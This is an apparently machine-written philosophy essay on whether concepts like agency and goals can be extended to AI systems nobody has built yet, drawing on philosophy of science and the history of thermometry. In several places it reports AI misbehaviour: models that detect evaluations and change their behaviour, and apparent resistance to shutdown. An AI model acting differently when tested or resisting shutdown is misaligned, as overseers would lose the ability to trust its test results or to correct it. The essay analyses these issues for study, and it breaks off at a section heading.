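# Extending concepts such as agency, goal and general intelligence to AI systems not yet observed

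## What it means to apply a concept to systems nobody has observed

People formed the concepts of agent, goal and intelligence by watching one another and animals. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use these concepts to predict the behaviour of machines that do not exist yet. A typical prediction is that a future AI system will have goals and will resist interference with them. Anyone who predicts this extends the concept of a goal by applying it to a kind of case outside the range in which people formed and tested it. Extending a concept is not wrong in itself. Physicists speak of the temperature at the centre of the sun, where no thermometer could survive. But they had to justify doing so, and it is fair to ask what would justify extending the concept of a goal to future AI systems.

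The prediction depends on three unstated questions. The first is whether "goal" has a definite meaning when applied to such a system. If it does, the second is whether the system has a goal in that sense. If the system does have one, the third is whether it also behaves as we expect anything with a goal to behave, by persisting in the goal, looking for means to it and avoiding obstruction.

For people, the meaning of "having a goal" is clear enough for most purposes, because we can ask them what they want and watch what they give up to get it. It is less clear for simple machines. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, describes a heater's thermostat as having preferences "embedded" in it, though the thermostat arguably does not know them. The section also treats whether a thing has purposes at all as a modelling assumption. It may be useful to model a drug-sniffing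 dog as having goals, but unnecessary to do so for a dog that is just part of the environment. If having a goal means only being modelled as having one, then "the system will have goals" describes a modeller's choice, and it is hard to see what observation could prove it wrong.

Suppose someone defines a system as having a goal if it brings about the same outcome from many starting points and adjusts when something gets in the way. Whether a particular future system will meet that definition is then a question of fact, and the answer depends on how its builders make it.

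A person who behaves in one of the ways typical of having a goal usually behaves in the others too, so it is easy to overlook that inferring the others is a generalisation. The generalisation can fail with insects. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes the female sphex wasp, which stings a caterpillar, drags it to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and then drags it inside as food for her young. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, even after dozens of such interventions. An observer who had watched only undisturbed wasps would have credited her with the goal of stocking a nest and expected her to change her method when it kept failing. She persists, but she does not look for another method. Evidence that an AI system behaves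 in one of the ways typical of goals is therefore weak evidence that it behaves in the others.

The problem remains even if we define goals so that a system has a goal only if it resists interference with that goal. It then follows trivially that a system with goals will resist, but we still have to show that the system will have goals in this demanding sense.

How much of this is a matter of words? Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, refused to settle "Can machines think?" by surveying how people use "think". He put a game in its place, in which an interrogator exchanging typed messages tries to tell a machine from a person. He did expect usage to move: by the end of the century, Turing thought, one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, went further. Whether robots are conscious, he held, "calls for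 a decision and not for a discovery", and until we decide whether to treat them as members of our linguistic community, the statement that they are conscious has no truth value. (He would have preferred to extend the concept.)

We may likewise have to decide what "goal" means when applied to unfamiliar machines, but we cannot decide whether generalisations about goals hold for them. Putnam could leave the matter to a decision because he had stipulated a robot that obeys the same psychological theory as a human being, so its behaviour was not in doubt. Nobody can stipulate that about a future AI system, and deciding how to describe the system does not settle whether it will accept being switched off.

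### Language models, training and utility

Most of the systems now in dispute are language models or have one at their core. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It runs on a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In training, an automatic procedure runs the network on an enormous number of examples and changes the connection strengths to reduce its errors. Programmers do not write the rules the network follows, so a reader could not look up the model's goal, if it has one, in a line of code.

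In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at championship level this way, by playing against itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, explain that researchers in this field call the learner "the agent" and treat maximising reward over time as its aim. Researchers therefore describe a system in terms of goals before anyone has examined what it learned. But the reward is something the training procedure uses, and the system may not have adopted it as a goal. A system that scores well may have come to pursue whatever earned the reward, or something that merely coincided with it, or it may have learned many habits that happened to work.

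In the industry, an "AI agent" is usually a language model inside software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and take many steps to finish a task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition is broader and covers systems able to perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action in several domains with limited outside control. It does not require human-like mental states. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that the goals mostly come from outside the system. For example, a passenger names the destination, and a driverless car works out the route. Such a car is a useful test of the prediction about resistance. It avoids obstruction by steering around a fallen tree, but it does not resist when the passenger changes the destination.

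A utility function represents a set of preferences by assigning every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If *U(o)* is the number for outcome *o*, and *P(o | a)* is the probability that action *a* leads to it, the expected utility of the action is the sum of *P(o | a)* × *U(o)* over all outcomes. A utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, it prefers a 50 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 20 to a 90 per cent chance of one with utility 10, if the alternative in each case has utility 0, because the expected utilities are 10 and 9. Few people are so consistent, and whether AI systems will be is one of the main points in dispute.

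### Three senses of "agent"

In the broad textbook sense, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Gini (2019) points out in *Introduction to Intelligent Agents* that every program is then an agent, if the environment is whatever provides the input and receives the output. Russell and Norvig offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They grant that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =". Doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator, which is an agent in the broad sense but pursues no goal.

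A narrower sense requires the pursuit of a goal: the system works towards some outcome over time and adjusts to circumstances. Chai and Railton break this down into seven capacities, which come in degrees:

- representing the environment and the available behaviours
- having goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- deciding between them
- planning and monitoring oneself
- learning from surprises
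- doing all this more or less independently

They call the set a "functional kind" because the capacities work together to make certain tasks possible. Whether agency is also a natural kind, a grouping that follows the structure of the world and so supports predictions, is a separate question. Their simplest example is a sponge larva. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. A grain of sand carried by a current might follow the same path, but the explanation would be quite different.

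The larva does not act for reasons, which is what most philosophers have required of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard account on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and intentional action is closely connected with acting for a reason. In the best-known version, the right sort of desire and belief cause the act, as when I press a switch because I want to see and believe it will help. Daniel Dennett, who calls his view the intentional stance, thinks it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, while most defenders of the standard account require the right internal states to actually exist. On either view, someone can act for a reason without pursuing a goal through difficulties. A man who presses the switch, finds the bulb dead and gives up without trying anything else has still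 acted for a reason.

Specialists also divide the subject in other ways and do not agree on one. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium that the AI consortium IVADO held in May 2026. There, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency (goal-directed, adaptive behaviour), intentional agency (which adds beliefs, desires and intentions) and rational agency (which adds the ability to revise these in the light of reasons). The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense. Some participants took apparent resistance to shutdown in advanced systems as a possible sign of emerging agency, and others replied that behaviour alone does not justify attributing real desires. This dispute matters less to the prediction about future systems than it may seem, because a system that reliably prevented its operators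 from switching it off would make the second half of the prediction true as a description of behaviour, whether or not we attributed desires to it.

### An argument that changes its subject

The danger of having several senses in circulation is that an argument can start with one and finish with another. Consider:

1. Every AI system is an agent.
2. Agents have stable aims and resist interference with them.
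3. Therefore every future AI system will have stable aims and resist interference with them.

The argument equivocates on the word "agent". Premise 1 is true if an agent is a program that perceives and acts, while premise 2 is plausible if an agent is a being with stable aims. The conclusion follows only if both premises are true under the same definition. Under the first definition, the calculator is a counterexample to premise 2, and under the second, premise 1 assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

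Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suspects that the meaning of "goal-directed" shifts partway through the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. The argument first gives several reasons to expect goal-directed systems: they would be economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences may have grounds to make itself more consistent. The next step is that a goal-directed system would want control over practically everything, since almost any resource helps with almost any goal. That step works for a utility maximiser, but Grace argues that it is unclear whether the earlier reasons all lead to one.

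Grace uses a spectrum of systems to show that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every effective route to it. At one end is a thermostat. Further along is a thermostat that also manages the windows, and at the far end is a system that takes every well-priced opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees, including buying research and building a mining empire. All of them tend to bring about the same outcome. Grace also imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of "if X, then Y" reflexes, which reliably tidies the house but has no inclination to find strange new ways of getting houses tidy. A buyer might well prefer this robot to a real maximiser, which would be hard to live with.

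This does not show that the standard argument fails. Grace herself thinks that the pressure towards consistency, if it is real, is broadly a pressure towards utility maximisation. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already addresses her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. This is the right form of reply, because a charge of equivocation can be answered by choosing one sense of "goal-directed", keeping to it, and showing that each step is still plausible.

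### Four kinds of unobserved case

"Systems nobody has observed" is itself a loose phrase, and the evidence one can hope for varies a great deal with what it covers.

The least extreme case is an existing model in a situation where nobody has tested it. Someone could in principle run the test, but the tests already done may be a poor sample of the situations to come. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behaviour in response. If a model accepts correction whenever it detects a test, its test results are little evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

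Another case is the next model of a familiar design, which is much like its predecessors but is bigger or has had more training. One can extrapolate from the earlier models, but Turing warned of how this can go wrong. He observed that people had seen thousands of machines, all built for narrow purposes and useless for anything slightly different, and had naturally concluded that all machines must be like that. Many of those limitations came from very small storage capacity, which was about to increase. A trait that every model so far has shared, whether docility or a habit of cheating on tests, will carry over to the next model only if its cause does too.

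Nobody has observations to extrapolate from for a design that hasn't been built, so claims about it have to rest on general theory about what training tends to produce, what buyers will pay for, or what any capable decision-maker must be like. Grace guessed in 2022 that the training methods of the day produced something closer to her bundle of reflexes than to a maximiser, and immediately added, "But present systems aren't the concern." Someone who reasons that way has given up the most direct evidence and needs a theory good enough to replace it.

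The last kind of system is merely possible, such as a perfect utility maximiser. Grace notes that the computation it would need is intractable, so any physical system with goals can only approximate it. Conclusions that follow from the definition of such a system are certain, but applying them to a machine that engineers will build requires further claims about how closely the machine resembles the ideal and whether a system close to the ideal behaves in nearly the same way.

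Nobody has observed a future system yet, though someone could, but its goals are arguably unobservable, since even with an existing model we see only text and actions. Like "temperature", "goal" in this use is a theoretical term, a word for something we don't observe directly but introduce to explain or organise what we do observe. Putnam denied that ordinary psychological words work like this. He objected that if "angry" were a theoretical term, "I am angry" would be a hypothesis, which it plainly is not. This objection relies on the first person, so it is much weaker against a statement about the goals of a machine that nobody has built, which could hardly be anything but a hypothesis.

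## Empiricist and realist accounts of theoretical terms

Philosophers of science have argued for a century about how a word for something nobody directly observes gets its meaning, and how far that meaning extends. Their examples have mostly been words such as "length", "soluble" and "electron". Empiricists tie the meaning of such a word, or our right to believe statements that contain it, to observation. Realists think that the terms of a successful theory name things that exist whether or not anyone can observe them. The accounts differ most over cases that nobody has examined, so they bear directly on applying the word "goal" to future machines.

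Suppose a company plans to build an AI system to arrange vaccine deliveries to a hospital, and someone predicts that the system will have the goal of getting the vaccine there. What does this prediction mean before the system exists, and what would justify believing it?

### Concepts as measuring operations

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ones, which left him asking what "pressure" meant where no gauge had ever worked. In 1927 he answered that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains this doctrine through his main example, length. We measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler, to the moon by timing light there and back, and to a remote star by a long chain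 of reasoning. Bridgman concluded that these are different concepts and strictly ought to have different names. If two operations give the same numbers wherever we can perform both, we have only a practical reason to keep one name.

An engineer who wants to know whether the vaccine system has goal G might close a road and see whether the system finds another. We usually find out what people want in other ways, so on Bridgman's view we have two concepts of a goal, and nothing we know about people with goals carries over to the system just because we use the same word. Bridgman could still make sense of the prediction that the system will find a way round a closed road, since it describes an operation and its result. But the prediction that the system will ignore a dispatcher who cancels the delivery describes another operation and needs its own experiment.

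We can block people as well as AI systems, but the two may not involve the same operation. Bridgman considered a similar case. We could measure a moving street car by climbing aboard with the ruler we use for stationary objects, but this would raise new questions that only experiment could answer, such as how to jump on and whether the ruler's material now matters. Blocking a person usually means something like locking a door. With software, closing a road, withdrawing a tool, refusing a permission and typing "stop" might all count as blocking, and a system that finds a way round the closed road may obey the typed instruction at once.

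Few philosophers now accept operationalism as a theory of meaning. *Operationism again* objects that unless some underlying concept connects two operations, their agreement means no more than a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly both reading 37. Einstein, whose work had inspired Bridgman, told him that the assertions of a physical theory need not each be testable on their own. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argues that a concept always means more than the operations used to measure it, so it can stay the same when the method changes. But Bridgman's warning that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff" does not depend on operationalism, since we can apply the word "goal" to anything without breaking a rule of grammar.

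### The match that nobody put in water

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who tried in the 1920s and 1930s to rid philosophy of claims that experience could not bear on. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), he argues that "soluble in water" cannot be defined as "dissolves whenever it is put in water". By that definition, a wooden match that burnt up yesterday without ever having been in water was soluble, because it was never put in water and so never failed to dissolve there. The same problem arises if we say that a system has goal G if it finds another route whenever someone blocks it. A pocket calculator that was crushed before anyone blocked it would have had every goal, including delivering vaccine.

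Carnap avoided this by putting the test first, in what he called a reduction sentence. For solubility it runs: if someone puts *x* in water, then *x* is soluble if and only if it dissolves. For goals it would be:

If someone blocks *x* on the way to G, then *x* has goal G if and only if *x* finds another route.

In symbols, with → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if":

*Block(x) → (Goal(x) ↔ Reroute(x))*

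This lets us apply the word "goal" to every system that somebody blocks, but it doesn't let us say whether the crushed calculator had the goal. Carnap thought that scientists prefer to leave untested cases open until they know more, rather than settle them all one way by definition.

The prediction about the vaccine system is therefore meaningful. Carnap calls a sentence confirmable if we can describe possible observations that would confirm it, even if circumstances prevent us from making them. In this case, we would build the system, close a road and watch what it does. But the reduction sentence by itself gives us no reason to expect one result over the other.

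Laws can fill some of the gap. We know that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, and that other pieces of wood do not dissolve, so we can say that the match was insoluble. If we knew that two systems with the same design and training always have the same goals, we could ascribe a goal to an untested copy of a tested system. Such a law would not help with a new design, just as the law about substances does not help if nobody has put a sample of the substance in water. Carnap admits that this is partly a matter of convention, since we discover the laws where the word already has a meaning and then decide to use the word so that they remain true elsewhere.

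To see how much a convention can achieve, suppose we add another test for the same goal: if someone offers *x* an easier task in place of G, then *x* has goal G if and only if *x* declines.

*Offer(x) → (Goal(x) ↔ Decline(x))*

From the two sentences together it follows that

*(Block(x) and Offer(x)) → (Reroute(x) ↔ Decline(x))*

The resulting claim is about behaviour and no longer contains the word "goal": any system that faces both tests will find another route if and only if it declines the easier task. This may be false. Carnap noticed the same thing about electric current, which we can measure by the heat in a wire, the movement of a magnetic needle or the amount of silver that separates from a solution. Anyone who treats these as measures of one quantity is asserting that they agree. Similarly, if we add resistance to being switched off as a further test of having a goal, we assert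 that its results agree with those of the other tests, and we can't make that true by convention.

The reduction sentence can also lead to a contradiction when a system acts differently at different times. A system might find another route on Monday and give up on Tuesday. If having a goal is a lasting property, the sentence then implies that the system both has goal G and lacks it. We can avoid the contradiction by saying that it had the goal only on Monday, but then we can't infer anything about Tuesday from Monday's test unless we also know that goals of this sort last. The problem is practical as well as logical for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

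### Cases no rule foresees

Carnap expected the undefined region to shrink as scientists learned more, but Friedrich Waismann, another member of the Vienna Circle, argued that it can never vanish. In Margalit's summary in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because we cannot imagine all those situations beforehand. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) sets out the steps behind this: we cannot completely verify a statement because we cannot completely define its terms, and we cannot do that because we cannot completely describe anything we meet in experience.

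Waismann called this feature of words open texture, and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people's use of it varies, whereas "mother" was definite until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. There is no point in asking which of them is the real mother, because the word was not made for such a case.

Cases like this could arise for the vaccine system. Suppose the company runs a thousand copies of it. When the road closes, nearly all of them give up, but three exchange messages and complete the delivery between them. Or the system gives up on Monday, engineers retrain it overnight, and on Tuesday it finds another route. Is the system that found the route the same one that gave up? We have never needed a rule for such cases, because a person has one body and nobody retrains a person overnight.

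Ben-Yami objects in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction is worth keeping here because we may know whether the vaccine arrived even if we are unsure what to call the behaviour of the thousand copies.

### Defining a goal by its role

Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929 that one could state a scientific theory without its theoretical terms, and David Lewis later turned the idea into a way of defining them. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) gives the example of a detective who tells the company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, Z received a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners know only what the detective has said about X,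 Y and Z. If they then discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that the story is true of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

We can tell a similar story about the vaccine system, with two unfamiliar names in it: *g* for its goal state and *b* for its belief state. It might go like this. Information about roads and stocks changes *b*. While *b* changes, *g* stays the same. Together they cause whatever action *b* represents as leading to delivery, so that when a road closes they cause the system to choose another. Write the whole story as *T[g, b]*. To get the Ramsey sentence, we replace the names with variables and put "there exist" (∃) in front:

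*∃x ∃y T[x, y]*

In words, the system has some states *x* and *y* that are related to its inputs, its actions and each other in the way the story describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) points out that this sentence has the same observational consequences as the original theory. Someone who dislikes talk of machines having goals can therefore drop the word "goal" and keep every prediction about behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything in the system will do what the story describes.

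Lewis then puts the names back by definition:

*⟨g, b⟩ = the one pair ⟨x, y⟩ such that T[x, y]*

The goal state is whatever fills the goal's role in the story. In his earlier *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis stresses that the rest of the vocabulary need not be observational, as long as we already understood it. He also allows that different states may fill the same role in different species, so nothing in the vaccine system has to resemble a human nerve cell. This makes his account one of those that most readily allow machines to have goals, and it lets us say in advance exactly what would have to be true of the system for it to have one.

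If nothing fills the role that a theory gives a term, the term names nothing. Phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, does not exist, so "phlogiston" names nothing. Likewise, if the vaccine system turns out to be a bundle of habits, with no lasting state that combines with beliefs to produce actions, "its goal" names nothing, although we understand the phrase, just as we understand "the moon of Venus". Lewis allows for small mistakes. If the detective said that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the names still belong to whoever comes nearest to fitting the story, provided they come near enough.

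More than one thing may also fill the role. Suppose that engineers trained two parts of the system separately, and that each contains a pair of states that fits the story. Lewis thinks *g* would then name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. This seems harsh, since most people would sooner say that the system has its goal twice over. He hoped that good theories would seldom face this problem. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he observes that a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing. So adding "resists being switched off" to the theory of goals makes it more likely that nothing in the vaccine system will fit it.

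Lewis's account raises another problem for deriving resistance from the meaning of "goal". Lewis collects the platitudes that everybody knows about the mind, and requires only that most of them be true for mental words to name anything. Suppose there are ten platitudes about goals and the vaccine system satisfies nine. By Lewis's standard it has a goal, but the tenth platitude may be that those who have a goal resist anyone who tries to stop them. So learning that a system has a goal does not tell us that any particular platitude is true of it.

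### Naming a kind from samples

If a term is defined by its role in a theory, Rutherford and Bohr may have been talking about different things when they used the word "electron", because their theories of it differed. They may even have been talking about nothing, since later physicists rejected parts of both theories. Saul Kripke offered another picture, in which someone first attaches a name to a thing in a kind of baptism, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones. "Aristotle" names the man who once received that name, even if he never studied with Plato. Hilary Putnam took a similar view of words for kinds. "Water" names whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people called water, and it did so long before anyone knew that this nature was H₂O.

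For "goal", the samples are people and animals. On this view, the vaccine system will have a goal if it shares whatever underlying feature explains their behaviour, and finding another route is only evidence of that feature. Pyrite can look like gold, and a system might likewise pass every test we thought of without having the feature. If the feature is peculiar to nerve tissue, no computer will ever have a goal, but some computers may already have one if it is a way of organising information. The samples may also have no such feature in common.

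On a realist account of goals, if an AI system shared the feature that makes people persistent, we would have good reason to expect the rest of their goal-directed behaviour too, because it would have the same cause. But we cannot say whether a future system will have that feature until we know what it is, and we can use the word "goal" without knowing that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects purely causal accounts of theoretical terms. Kripke hardly explains how anyone could baptise something that nobody can perceive, and scientists have to know enough about what they are discussing to recognise it. Putnam had abandoned his own version by 1980. Stathis Psillos's mixed account looks more promising. It holds that a term refers to whatever fits a core causal description, and that two terms from different theories refer to the same thing only if the later description includes the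 properties that make the thing the kind of thing it is. Psillos does not explain how to recognise those properties, which is most of the difficulty in extending "goal" to AI systems not yet observed.

Most of these philosophers assume that a theoretical term keeps the same meaning wherever scientists apply the theory. De Benedetto (2024), in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, challenges this assumption for "force", "gene" and "hardness". De Benedetto argues that scientists construct such concepts to serve a purpose, much as a family decides what belongs under "things to take on vacation". If "goal" is a concept of this sort, biologists and AI engineers may each have a good version of it, and a generalisation that holds for one version need not hold for the other.

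### Unobserved but observable

How much of the prediction an empiricist may believe is a separate question from what it means. In *Against Transcendental Empiricism* (1993), Bas van Fraassen describes empiricism as a stance, an attitude to science and explanation that cannot be reduced to a belief about the world. This attitude includes dissatisfaction with explanations that merely postulate something nobody has met in experience. Such an empiricist would be dissatisfied with the explanation that the vaccine system will persist because it has a goal, if the only reason to suppose it has a goal is that this would explain its persistence.

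In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen had worked out a version called constructive empiricism. He takes theories literally, so a theory about electrons is about electrons and is either true or false. But he distinguishes accepting a theory from believing that it is true. Accepting a theory means committing oneself to working with it and believing that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it implies about observable things and events is correct. One can do this without believing in electrons. Someone could likewise accept the story about *g* and *b*, trusting its predictions of what the vaccine system will do while suspending judgement on whether the system contains any such states.

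Even an empiricist this cautious can hold some beliefs about systems that do not exist yet, because what nobody has observed may still be observable. Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if we would perceive it in suitable circumstances. The moons of Jupiter qualify, although we need a telescope to see them from here, because an astronaut who went close enough could see them with the naked eye. People will be able to observe what the vaccine system does in much the same sense, including whether the vans take another road and whether the deliveries stop when the dispatcher cancels them. Empirical adequacy covers all observable events, including future ones and ones that nobody records, so a constructive empiricist may believe a prediction about what the system will visibly do.

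Van Fraassen includes conjectures that scientists regard as open to testing among the beliefs of the ideally sober person whom empiricists admire. "The system will ignore cancellations" meets this standard, but so does "the system will obey cancellations", since he holds that if a hypothesis is scientifically respectable, its opposite is too. Meeting the standard is therefore not enough reason to believe either prediction. To choose between them, we need an induction from what people, animals and existing models have done to what a new system will do. Realists need one too, because someone who is certain that goals are real states with real effects still has to give a reason for thinking that this system will have a goal.

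### Facts that license an inference

Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism*, thinks that other philosophers of science have made empiricism needlessly pessimistic about induction. He describes a "Big-E" Empiricism, which claims that only experience can inform us about the world and that it informs us only of the content of experience itself. His small-e version keeps the first claim but drops the second, so experience can support the truth of conclusions that go far beyond it. Norton blames van Fraassen for much of the pessimism. This is a little unfair, because anyone who believes that a theory is empirically adequate already believes a great deal about events that nobody has experienced.

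Norton's account of induction is more useful here. In his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject justify inferences within that subject, and no general rule holds everywhere, including the one textbooks often give, that if all the As we have seen were B, the next A will be B. Marie Curie, for instance, inferred the crystal form of radium chloride in general from the little she had. *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2024), a draft chapter of Norton's book, argues that her inference was justified by a fact about crystals known as Haüy's principle, roughly that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. The same reasoning would fail for the melting point of wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures and the melting point of one lump is a poor guide to that of the next.

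One argument is that every delivery system so far has stopped when a dispatcher told it to, so the next one will too. As with Turing's narrow machines, the strength of this argument depends on what caused the record. If training made the earlier systems responsive to dispatchers, and the new system will get the same training with the same effect, the record supports the prediction. If they stopped only because they had no means of carrying on, the record is no evidence about a system that has the means. Norton's theory therefore doesn't justify simply projecting a good record forward, a habit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has attacked in people who appeal to empiricism. Nor does it justify the opposite argument, that determined people resist interference and so a determined machine will, unless some fact connects the two cases.

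For Norton, experience is a continuous physical process that connects us with what we are investigating, such as light that travels from a comet to a photographic plate. Observation through instruments counts as much as observation with the naked eye. He warns against assuming that a subject lies beyond the reach of experience, and recalls that Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that we could never know the chemical composition of the sun. Within a few decades, Norman Lockyer had found a line in sunlight produced by a new element, helium. But the sun already existed and was shining, whereas no physical process can reach us from a system that nobody has built. All our evidence about such a system must therefore come from other things, together with some fact that will also hold of the new system.

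Astronomers make a similar inference when they measure how fast some galaxies are receding and conclude that the unmeasured ones are receding too. But they can draw on a mature science, and Norton's confidence in induction rests largely on mature sciences, where the evidence is rich enough for the background facts to support one another. The study of what training produces in neural networks is much younger. We could wait until we have built the vaccine system and then test it. That may be good enough for a delivery service, but people who fear what a far more capable system would do want an answer before anyone builds it.

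### The accounts compared

| Account | What "the vaccine system will have goal G" means | What we can say before anyone builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgman | It will pass a specified test, such as finding another route when someone closes a road. | We can predict the result of that test, but other tests need predictions of their own. |
| Carnap | If someone blocks it, it will find another route. If nobody ever does, the statement has no settled meaning. | We cannot ascribe the goal or deny it unless a law connects the system with ones we have tested. |
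| Waismann | It will satisfy our rules for using "goal", which do not cover every case. | We may have to decide some cases when they arise. |
| Ramsey and Lewis | Something in it will fill the role that our theory of goals describes. | We can spell out what would make the statement true, but not whether anything will fill the role. |
| Kripke and Putnam | It will share the underlying feature that explains goal-seeking in people and animals. | Very little, until someone discovers what that feature is. |
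| van Fraassen | Exactly what it appears to mean, and it is either true or false. | With enough evidence we can believe predictions about visible behaviour, while leaving the inner state open. |
| Norton | He offers a theory of evidence, which fits any of these meanings. | Whatever the known facts about such systems license us to infer. |

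## How temperature was extended beyond the thermometer

In the eighteenth century, long before Bridgman's gauges broke, people wanted to measure temperatures beyond the range of their thermometers. Mercury freezes at about −39°F and boils at about 675°F, so a mercury thermometer can't measure the worst cold of a Siberian winter or the heat of a potter's kiln. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines how experimenters solved this problem, and it is probably the most detailed study of how scientists extend a concept beyond the range of the instruments first used to measure it. The experimenters eventually succeeded, but they first made mistakes that anyone who hopes to measure the goals of unfamiliar machines could repeat.

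### Below the freezing point of mercury

Johann Gmelin was exploring Siberia in the winter of 1734–35 when the mercury in his thermometer fell to −120°F at Yeniseisk. He trusted the reading because, he wrote, a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". But the mercury had begun to freeze, and mercury shrinks as it solidifies, so the reading was far too low. Charles Blagden's *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783) concluded that the air was probably only a few degrees colder than −39°F.

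Two winters later, at Yakutsk, an acquaintance told Gmelin that the mercury in his barometer had frozen. Gmelin found it broken up into little cylinders and blamed moisture left behind when the owner cleaned it with vinegar and salt. The same mercury, once dried, did not freeze again in what Gmelin took to be much greater cold, so he dismissed the earlier freezing, which was evidence that his thermometer had stopped working. But as Blagden points out, he knew that the cold was greater only from that thermometer, which was unreliable below the point where mercury freezes.

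In St Petersburg in 1759, Joseph Adam Braun showed that mercury can freeze. He chilled a thermometer in nitric acid and snow, broke the bulb and found a solid metal that flattened under a pestle. But he still mistook the large drops in his thermometer readings, one of them to −352°F, for real drops in temperature.

Henry Cavendish designed an apparatus for finding the freezing point of mercury for Thomas Hutchins, the governor of Albany Fort on Hudson's Bay. Hutchins reported his trials in *Experiments for Ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation* (1783). A small mercury thermometer sat inside a glass cylinder of mercury, which stood in a freezing mixture. A liquid stays at its freezing point while it solidifies, so the inner thermometer should stop falling when the mercury around it began to freeze. In the first trial it stayed at −40 for about half an hour. Another mercury thermometer,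 placed directly in the mixture, fell to −448 as its mercury froze, although alcohol thermometers showed that the mixture was less than three degrees colder than freezing mercury. In *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (1783), Cavendish corrected for an error in the scale's markings and put the freezing point at −39°F.

This figure depended on an unproved assumption. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, notes that Cavendish had to assume that mercury contracts regularly all the way down to its freezing point. Hutchins's alcohol thermometers gave grounds for doubt, because they read only about −29 or −30 in the same freezing mercury. Blagden thought that mercury expanded and contracted more evenly with equal changes of heat than other liquids did, and he was content to convert the alcohol readings into mercury degrees.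 But the two liquids disagreed by ten degrees, and a sceptic could fairly have asked why the alcohol readings should be adjusted rather than the mercury ones.

In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet used a paste of solid carbon dioxide and ether, much colder than freezing mercury, to compare an air thermometer with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals (here bismuth and copper) that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. The two agreed. He then used the thermocouple to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C (−40.9°F), and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, quotes Chang's verdict that Pouillet had established an "impressive consistent ring of measurement methods". Between the freezing point of water and the temperature of the paste, the expansion of air, the strength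 of the current and the expansion of alcohol all seemed to vary in proportion to one another. This did not prove that any one of them varied regularly with temperature, but if none did, a gas, a liquid and an electric current must all have deviated in the same way, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would.

### Wedgwood's clay

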